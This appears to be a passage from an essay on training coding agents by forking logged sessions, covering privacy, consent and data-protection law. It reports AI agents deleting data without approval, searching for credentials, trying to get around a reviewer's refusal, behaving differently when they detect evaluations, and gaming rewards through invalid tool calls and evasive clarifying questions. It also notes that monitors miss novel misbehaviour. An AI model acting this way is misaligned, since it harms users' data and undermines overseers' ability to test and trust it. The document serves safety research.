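The researchers measured how well GPT-5.2's conversations suited GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 was already a finished model. A model in training, however, changes with every update, and forked training deliberately changes the behaviour that led to the logged situations.

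The closest evidence for agents comes from OpenAI, which uses a tool simulator to resample its own staff's coding sessions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then monitored real internal use and found increases of a similar size. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete. Without asking, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others, one of which may have held unsaved work.

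A developer would want to fork that session just before the substitution. However, the successful forecast is a weaker test of old logs than it looks, because some of the prefixes came from a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The sample included only tasks whose conversation and workspace OpenAI could recover, so it may under-represent work that depends on outside systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redid the final turn of every task. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts (0.135%) at severity 3 or above, and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though several other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer. If a developer had chosen forks in proportion to Sol's mistakes, Astra would have had too little practice at avoiding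 credential searches.

### Whether models notice the simulation

Models often recognise conventional safety tests, and may behave better in them than in real use. OpenAI measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Sign of awareness | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, GPT-5.2 classifies the session as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
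| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated deployments were close to real traffic on all three measures. The classifier seemed to rely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, which real prefixes seldom contain. But the simulations were mostly short chats in which the model wrote only one response, and an agent that works in a rebuilt environment for thirty steps has many more chances to notice something odd.

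Newer agents seem to suspect an evaluation more often. In the comparison on internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of simulated sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may come from differences between models rather than from the simulation. The simulated sessions still looked more real to Astra than conventional tests did. When the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Astra in scenarios of Apollo's own, the rate was between 41% and 51%, depending on how long the model reasoned.

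Astra had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol even in tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain Astra's better record. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what appeared in its written reasoning.

Awareness of a simulated environment can affect what a model learns in training, as well as distort measurements. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes spot a fake environment and then try out tricks to earn more reward. He gave no rates, but any trick that works becomes more common with each update. On the invented server, a clock that is three months off or a web service without visitors might reveal the simulation.

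### Learning from live users instead

Cursor also trains directly on real use, so it doesn't need to simulate anything. Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is the hardest part of a coding session to simulate, much harder than the computer. After each round of user feedback, Cursor updates its Composer model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains in usefulness, and the three metrics don't measure safety.

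The short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly on-policy, because the model that learns from a session is almost the same as the one that produced it. Jackson and colleagues explain that user reactions are a noisy signal and require large batches even with data this recent. Older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Forked training gets part of the benefit of on-policy data even with old prefixes.

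Composer learned at least two ways to cheat during training. One arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as failures. Forked training could easily create the same loophole. If the developer discards every continuation that makes a call the rebuilt environment can't answer, the model can learn to make such calls when it is likely to fail.

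Composer's other trick, which looked like caution, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It learned to do this because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. At step 41, asking the user about `pg_old` may be sensible or may be a way to avoid the task, and a reward that never penalises questions will encourage both.

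Real-time training has no safe way to try a dangerous action repeatedly. In the Sequoia interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for Composer's training, points out that a simulation allows 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, while a live user provides only one. A failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time. A live system would have to destroy eight customers' only backups to learn from eight such deletions, whereas a forked group would delete eight simulated copies of one customer's backup.

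Live feedback can also come too early. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If an agent frees 200 GB of disk space by deleting the only backup, the user will probably be satisfied at first and may not discover the loss until the main database fails weeks later. By then, many rounds of training may have reinforced the deletion.

The two methods can work together. Cursor already trains Composer in simulated environments before it learns from users, because people won't use a bad model long enough to improve it. Live use could then supply fresh sessions, and the developer could fork the dangerous ones offline.

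### Hazards that the log cuts short

Logs record danger incompletely because people and software often intervene before anything goes wrong. A log may then show that the agent proposed deleting a directory but not what the deletion would have done.

Human approval removes fewer hazards than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of agent autonomy, says new users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions. In that study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

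Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so manual approval filters out early hazards better than late ones.

Automatic review blocks far more dangerous commands than manual approval does. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a classifier that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment. At those rates, 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands would run under the classifier, compared with 864 under manual approval. That is good for users but leaves developers with fewer recorded consequences to learn from.

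A blocked command is still a good place to fork, because the agent has shown what it was about to do and the environment is undamaged. The developer has to run the command in a rebuilt copy to see its effects. Blocks may also be common. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contain at least one, though some will be false alarms. A developer who looked only for damage would mostly find the unusual commands that the classifier had missed.

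Blocking an action also creates a new kind of risky moment, when the agent has to decide what to do next. Logs from before automatic review contain few of these moments. OpenAI tests them with constructed workplace tasks that begin just after a reviewing model has refused an action. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did.

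Interruptions also leave a session without an outcome. If the user stops the agent just before it deletes `pg_old`, the log shows a decision the user objected to, which is useful for choosing a fork point. But users also interrupt agents because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail.

Some harm goes unnoticed, or is discovered only after the session ends. Developers can search for it with a monitor model, but monitors are best at finding the kinds of misbehaviour their instructions describe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitor correctly rated 97.6% of known severity-3 cases from internal use. When researchers removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of such cases at severity 3, but still rated 95% at severity 2 or higher. If people review only the most severe flags, they will miss many new kinds of hazard.

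Anthropic looked for unreported harm by having a model re-examine sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are probably much lower. The comparison was not randomised, and people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

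Even without any intervention, the worst hazards may be too rare to appear in the logs. OpenAI does not expect its forecasts to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the rule of three implies that many cases could still occur in later use even if a sample contains none. The forecasting study suggests oversampling situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. A developer could fork episodes from the same oversampled sessions without needing the correction.

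### Keeping training and test sessions apart

To check whether forked training worked, the developer needs to test the model on sessions it did not train on. Splitting sessions at random between the training and test sets is not enough, because one user's sessions have a lot in common. The invented server might appear in five of them, with the same directory names and the same empty `/mnt/backup`. If a random fifth of all sessions go into the test set and one of these five is among them, the chance that the other four are too is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The model will almost certainly have trained on the server it is tested on, so it may pass by remembering that the backup is missing, without having learned to check.

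All of a user's sessions should go into the same set, either training or test, along with those of colleagues who share a server or a code repository. All variants of a fork should also stay in one set. If the developer renames `pg_old` in one copy and puts a corrupt file in `/mnt/backup` in another, neither copy is an independent test of a model that trained on the other.

Separating by user still doesn't show whether the training will work on later sessions. If both sets cover the same months, they share the same tools, popular software and version of the deployed policy. It is fairer to train on sessions up to some date and test on later sessions from different users. The forecasting study used dates in a similar way, comparing its GPT-5.4 forecasts with conversations from a two-week window that began a week after release. The strictest test uses sessions from after the trained model's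 release, because only those contain the situations that its new behavior creates.

Anthropic's work on auto mode shows why a hidden test set is useful. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and withheld another. On the withheld set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing only on the shared attacks could not have shown whether the classifier had learned anything beyond those examples.

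When hazards are rare, this separation leaves few sessions for training or testing. Suppose a developer has found 50 sessions like the one on the invented server, each from a different user, and keeps ten for the test. Even if the trained model handles all ten correctly, its true failure rate on such hazards could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. As in training, extra continuations from the same ten servers would not make up for the lack of variety.

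## Privacy, consent and the law on reusing sessions

A fair test requires splitting sessions by user, which raises a privacy problem because the developer has to know which sessions came from the same person. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, in a copy from August 2026, explains that before using consumers' chats and coding sessions, the company separates them from user IDs. Replacing each ID with a random code would keep one person's sessions together, but anyone who recognised the person in one session could then identify the rest as theirs.

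Forking also requires the user's files, and often data about people who never used the agent. Providers' current terms mostly cover conversations, and European law is unsettled on using those third parties' data. Removing names and passwords can break the rebuilt environment. For most hazards, the best compromise is probably to use the real session to learn what went wrong, then train on an invented session with the same hazard.

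### What a fork has to copy

Training on a chat requires only its text. An exact copy of the invented server would include the customer records in `pg_old`, log files that probably list visitors' IP addresses, and a backup script that may contain the password for remote storage. For an office agent, the copy would include an inbox full of messages written by other people.

The developer also has to keep all this for a long time, because an accident may be discovered only weeks later and each new training run needs the environment again. Every group of eight continuations makes eight more copies. If a customer asks for their record to be deleted, the developer has to find it in the log, the snapshot, the copies and any output in which the model displayed it.

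*The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay on coding agents' terms as of January 2026, gives the example of a user who starts an agent in a documents folder and forgets that one of the notes contains a medical record. The essay also points out that transcripts capture how a person works and makes decisions, which no program can redact. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found identifying information in 16% of code-editing requests to a chatbot.

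### Four separate permissions

A provider might want to store a session, let staff read it, train on it or rebuild the workspace. A user who agrees to one of these has not agreed to the others, and existing terms treat them separately.

Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in a copy from December 2026, requires 30-day storage when businesses use its newest models, but Anthropic promises never to train on the stored data without the customer's express permission. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, from May 2026, Claude Code may ask users who have rated a session whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code removes known types of keys and uploads the rest unchanged, including source code. Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months but cannot train on it. An engineer could therefore study the deletion at step 41 in such a transcript, but could not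 use steps 1 to 40 as a training prefix.

OpenAI comes closest to asking about the workspace. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in a copy from August 2026, mentions a separate Codex control for "training on full environments", which the general privacy settings do not affect. The article does not define a full environment, but the separate control suggests that permission to train on a conversation doesn't extend to everything the agent could reach, such as the 212 GB of data that appears in the conversation only as the line "212G pg_old".

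Under Anthropic's consumer terms, training data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation (*Is my data used for model training?*, August 2026). A session in which the agent used connected services could therefore be missing tool results, and a developer would have to invent them before using the session as a prefix.

A safety exception also lets Anthropic use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that detect and enforce against misuse. That exception would be a weak basis for forking step 41, where the user broke no rule and the agent made the mistake.

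### Provider terms in 2026

Several providers now train on individual users' data by default. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's August 2025 change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents the same change as giving users a choice, which they had to make after 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude. The change applied to new and resumed sessions, so reopening an old session could bring it under the new terms.

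GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 25 March that training on individual Copilot users' data would begin on 24 April unless they opted out. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* makes training depend on a setting called Privacy Mode. The rules for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, depended on the type of account, according to the January essay.

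| Product | Terms as of | Training on sessions | Storage | Exclusions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude and Claude Code for individuals | May and August 2026 | If the user's model-improvement setting is on | 5 years if on, 30 days if off | Incognito chats, raw content from connected services |
| Anthropic: API | December 2026 | Only with express permission | 30 days for the newest models; transcripts of hosted agents until the customer deletes them | Some customers can arrange for no storage |
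| OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | August 2026 | Unless the user opts out | No period given | Temporary Chats; separate control for full Codex environments |
| OpenAI: API | November 2026 | Only if the customer opts in | Safety logs usually up to 30 days | Some customers can arrange for no storage |
| Google: Gemini CLI | January 2026 | Depends on the account | Free users' data anonymised, so they cannot have it deleted | Some account types exempt from training |
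| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | April 2026 | Unless the user opts out | No period given | Business and Enterprise accounts, stored private repositories |
| Cursor | June 2026 | If Privacy Mode is off | No period given | All customer data if Privacy Mode is on |

GitHub may hold the exact version of a private project that an agent was working on, which would make the project files easy to restore for a fork. But GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored copies. Its terms do allow training on what Copilot processes during a session, including code snippets, file names and the structure of the repository, but that leaves out the parts of the project the agent didn't see.

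Cursor's terms are broader. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on prompts, codebase data and the user's actions in the editor. Editor actions would show which files the user changed by hand, which command replay misses.

The sessions a provider may train on are often not the ones whose state it can recover. A provider that runs a business customer's agent in its own container could take a snapshot, but by default it isn't allowed to train on the session. A consumer who allows training might run the agent on a laptop that the provider cannot copy. Hosting the session doesn't guarantee a snapshot. OpenAI, for example, deletes the data in its API containers when they expire.

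In January, according to the essay, none of the agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let individual users delete a single transcript from the company's servers. By May, Anthropic allowed this for Claude Code sessions on the web.

### What the exclusions hide

The forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations of users who don't share their data, and all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, in this case because of technical limitations. The researchers describe their rates as most representative of the remaining conversations. Only the agentic experiment used Codex sessions, all from OpenAI employees.

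These limits are sensible for privacy, but they change which hazards a developer sees. Enterprise accounts are likely to expose an agent to live customer databases and approval rules that involve several people. Attachments can contain hidden instructions or somebody else's records. People may opt out because their work is confidential. OpenAI's employees probably have better backups and more experience of how agents fail than the owner of a small web service.

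Suppose that 70% of a million sessions come from businesses, and that agents meet a certain hazard once in 10,000 business sessions but only once in 100,000 consumer sessions. The full set then contains about 73 instances of this hazard. If the developer excludes businesses and half the consumers opt out, 15% of the sessions remain but only about 2% of the instances. Giving the remaining cases more weight cannot replace the kinds of hazard that occur only in business accounts.

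Feedback can skew the sample the other way. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a response, even if that user has opted out of training. If an agent makes an unwanted deletion in an opted-out user's session, that session could therefore enter the data if the user notices and gives a thumbs-down, but would stay out if nobody notices.

### European data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, which must be specific, informed and given through a clear action, so leaving a default setting switched on does not count. A provider that trains on users' data by default therefore usually relies on another basis, legitimate interests. GitHub names this basis for its users in the European Economic Area and the UK.

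The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024* how the legal basis of legitimate interest applies to AI models. The developer must have a legitimate aim and must need the personal data to achieve it, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh that aim. Preventing agents from destroying data is clearly a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show, because a developer who could train on an invented server has little reason to copy a real one.

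The last part of the test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The Board mentions whether the data was public, what relationship the person has with the organisation, and the context in which the organisation collected the data. A user who has read a clear notice might expect the provider to train on a coding session. The customers listed in `pg_old` have no relationship with the provider, and their data was never public.

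The GDPR also limits the use of personal data to the purposes stated when it was collected and compatible ones. A provider that announced before the session that it would use the data for training has a stronger case than one that later decides to fork its old logs. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. An announcement that mentioned only "improving our services" would give weak support for re-running somebody's server to train an agent.

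For business accounts, the provider normally processes data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic explains that the customer is then the controller, the party that decides how to use the data. A provider that forked those sessions for its own training without permission would be acting as a controller itself and would need its own lawful basis.

### People who never used the agent

A user cannot consent on behalf of the customers whose records are in a database. If the provider relies on legitimate interests instead, it must normally tell those customers that it has their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Health records and other especially sensitive data need a further justification, such as explicit consent. Nobody has settled how these rules apply to a training environment that a provider rebuilt from a user's session.

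In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, some of which mention other people. The ruling offers limited guidance because it was preliminary and concerned public posts. A developer would have a much weaker case for training on a private customer database.

Anthropic's policy for people who are not its users, in a copy from December 2026, offers rights such as access, deletion and objection, depending on local law. Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that it may decline a request for a lawful reason. A customer in `pg_old` would also have no reason to contact Anthropic, and if a program had already replaced the customer's name, Anthropic might be unable to find the record. Anthropic decides how long to store data partly by how long it needs the data to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's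 behavior", a description that forking an accident would fit fairly well.

The right to erasure applies more clearly to logs and snapshots than to a model already trained on them. According to *Opinion 28/2024*, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete data and, in some cases, the model.

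In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The data remains personal for an organisation that can still match the pseudonyms to people. A provider that keeps its original logs would therefore benefit less from pseudonyms than an outside laboratory that receives only the altered copies.

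### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, promised users that it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts, but it kept the photos. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the company to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

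In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, which sells home cameras, let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent. The settlement included $5.8 million in refunds and required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Forking also reuses user data for training, so a developer who forks sessions without permission risks losing the trained model as well as the logs.

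In February 2024 the FTC warned that companies could break the law by quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on data they already hold. GitHub gave a month's notice and an opt-out, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. A provider that started rebuilding workspaces under an old permission for "product improvement" would have a weaker legal position.

### How well the safeguards work

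Automatic redaction misses many secrets. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, tested programs that search code for passwords and access keys. The most thorough, Gitleaks, found 88% of the secrets. If a workspace contains 20 secrets and each has an independent 88% chance of detection, the chance of finding them all is 8%. More than half of Gitleaks's alerts were false, and a redaction program that acted on those would replace harmless text that the environment may depend on.

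Removing clues to a person's identity is even harder. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who already knows a few harmless details could recover other facts from redacted text. By its measure, a commercial Microsoft redaction tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical cases. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could guess facts about Reddit users, such as location and income, from their comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and standard anonymisation tools did little to prevent this.

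Transcripts can also identify particular people. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. The interviews came from a public set that Anthropic had released. A coding session contains at least as many clues, since an unusual combination of software, project structure and error messages may match a public repository.

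The trained model might also reveal the data. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, found that models memorised far less of the data used for reinforcement learning than of the data they learned to imitate. This favours forking over training a model to imitate the logs. But most examples that a model had memorised during earlier imitation training stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

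Prefix masking should help protect private data, because the update doesn't train the model to reproduce the logged text, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* that a model could reproduce questions from its reinforcement learning data, although the training objective did not reward it for predicting them. A continuation can also copy private data into text that training does reinforce. If a model searches the database for a customer by name and then succeeds at the task, the update makes that command, including the name, more likely.

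### The cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the trained model. Formally, a training procedure M satisfies it if

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for every set S of possible trained models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In practice, the developer caps each user's contribution to an update and adds random noise to the total.

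*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) measured how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on a language-understanding test. Accuracy was 87.8% with ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without the privacy guarantee. The loss is small, but the guarantee is loose because, in the worst case, it allows one user's data to make some outcome about 800 (e^6.7) times as likely.

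Differential privacy would probably impair training more when it is applied to forking. The noise has to hide any one user's contribution, so it is larger relative to what the model is supposed to learn when the developer averages over fewer users. With the same noise and the same cap on each user's total contribution, the noise is 1,000 times as large relative to the average for 50 users as for 50,000. A rare hazard may appear on only 50 servers, and extra continuations from those servers don't help because the cap covers all of a user's continuations together. Differential privacy also conflicts with the purpose of safety forks, which is to teach the model from unusual sessions, because it suppresses the influence of unusual individuals.

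### When redaction breaks the replay

If a program replaces all 10,000 customer e-mail addresses on the simulated server with invented ones that are each five bytes shorter, the database shrinks by 50 KB. Its size no longer matches the log, so a strict check of command outputs may reject the session. Substitutes of equal length would preserve the size, but the checksum and compressed size would still change.

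To keep the model's history consistent with the disk, the developer has to replace each item the same way in messages, commands, outputs, files, file names and running programs. The developer has to unpack compressed archives first. A program with the old path in memory may crash when the path changes.

Redacting keys can give the model errors that the original agent never encountered. If the program replaces a storage password with "REDACTED", for example, the upload fails. A fake password works only with a stand-in service that accepts it. Codex's cloud version avoids part of this problem because OpenAI makes secrets available while it sets up the container and removes them before the agent starts. A snapshot taken at that point could include software from a private source without the password used to download it.

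Redaction can also remove the hazard without causing any error. If `pg_old` becomes `customer_database_only_copy`, the model can see from the name that it shouldn't delete the database, and if it becomes `dir_7`, the name no longer suggests an old database that looks safe to delete. An agent might email a confidential file to the wrong Anna Schmidt because two clients share the name, but that mistake becomes much less likely if the redaction program calls them Person 14 and Person 92. A model that finds "FAKE_KEY" in a settings file may conclude that it is in a test.

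### Alternatives to copying the real session

| Approach | Treatment of the session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent pseudonyms | Replace each name, path and key with the same substitute everywhere | Clues to identity remain, and replay may break |
| Synthetic twin | Build a different server with the same trap | The twin may be tidier or easier than the original |
| On-premises training | Train on the customer's own computers | The model leaves the provider's control, and its updates may reveal data |
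| Consented volunteers | Agree on snapshots, training and inspection before the session | Few rare hazards, and the volunteers' customers have not agreed |
| Employee-only data | Fork the provider's own staff's sessions | Unusual users and systems, and staff may feel unable to refuse |

A synthetic twin keeps the facts that made the session dangerous and replaces the rest with invented details. For step 41, those facts are an old-looking directory that holds the only copy of something valuable, an untested backup schedule, an empty backup directory and a request to free space quickly. The developer builds a server for a fictional business, fills its database with generated records and runs new versions of steps 1 to 40 there. The outputs of those commands become the prefix, so the history matches the disk from the start.

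The developer then has to check that the twin still leads the model into the same mistake. Someone with permission to use the original text could sample the model's next action from both prefixes without rebuilding the original server. Suppose the model deletes the directory in a quarter of the original samples but in none of 16 from the twin. If the twin had the same deletion rate, that would happen only 1% of the time, so the twin has probably lost a detail that mattered. The developer should also test whether anyone could trace the twin back to the real business, because a very unusual sequence of events can identify a company even without its name.

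Making a twin still involves personal data, because a person or a model has to read the original session. But this happens only once, and nobody has to keep the original for later training runs. The web service's customer records can stay on its server.

On-premises training would suit businesses that won't share their sessions. Providers already have arrangements for automatic safety monitoring of such customers. As of November 2026, OpenAI offers one in which the customer provides the storage. Anthropic has a similar scheme that puts safety data in the customer's own storage. A customer could also use this approach to find hazards and build twins of them. Sending the provider a finished twin would be much simpler than training a secret model on the customer's computers.

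Volunteers can agree to all four permissions before a session starts, while a snapshot is still possible. Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets an organisation's administrator opt in to sharing material for training, and OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs and outputs for evaluation and training. However, volunteer sessions will contain few examples of rare hazards. If 1,000 volunteers each run 100 sessions and a hazard occurs once in 20,000 sessions, the developer can expect five cases. Volunteers attracted by a reward may also differ from other users, as may have happened with WildChat, which offered free access to ChatGPT in return for transcripts.

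Employee sessions are the easiest to obtain with their full state. GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' data improved Copilot, with more accepted suggestions in several programming languages. This shows that employee data can help outside users, but not that employees encounter the same dangers as those users. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks, so a company would often need another lawful basis for using their sessions.

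### For and against using real sessions

The first argument for using real sessions is that it can protect other users from the same mistakes. If a provider ignores evidence in its logs that its agent sometimes destroys the only backup, another user will lose their data in the same way. Invented tests may not reproduce the clutter and half-working systems that led to the mistake. The people whose records are in the database can also be harmed when an agent deletes or leaks them. A strict rule against learning from accidents would protect these people's privacy but leave them exposed to further accidents.

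The case against reusing sessions is that people asked for help with a task and did not expect a company to rebuild their work environment and rerun a session that went badly thousands of times. A setting labelled "improve the model" gives them little notice of this, and their customers never saw the setting. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* adds that users may be training their own replacements, with cheap subscriptions as their only compensation. If users respond by opting out or hiding information from the agent, the logs also become a poorer record of real hazards.

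The argument from harm justifies studying accidents, given clear notice and strict limits on who can read the sessions. It is a much weaker justification for copying the database, because the right decision at step 41 depends on whether another copy of `pg_old` exists. An agent could learn to make that decision just as well with 212 GB of generated records as with the real ones.
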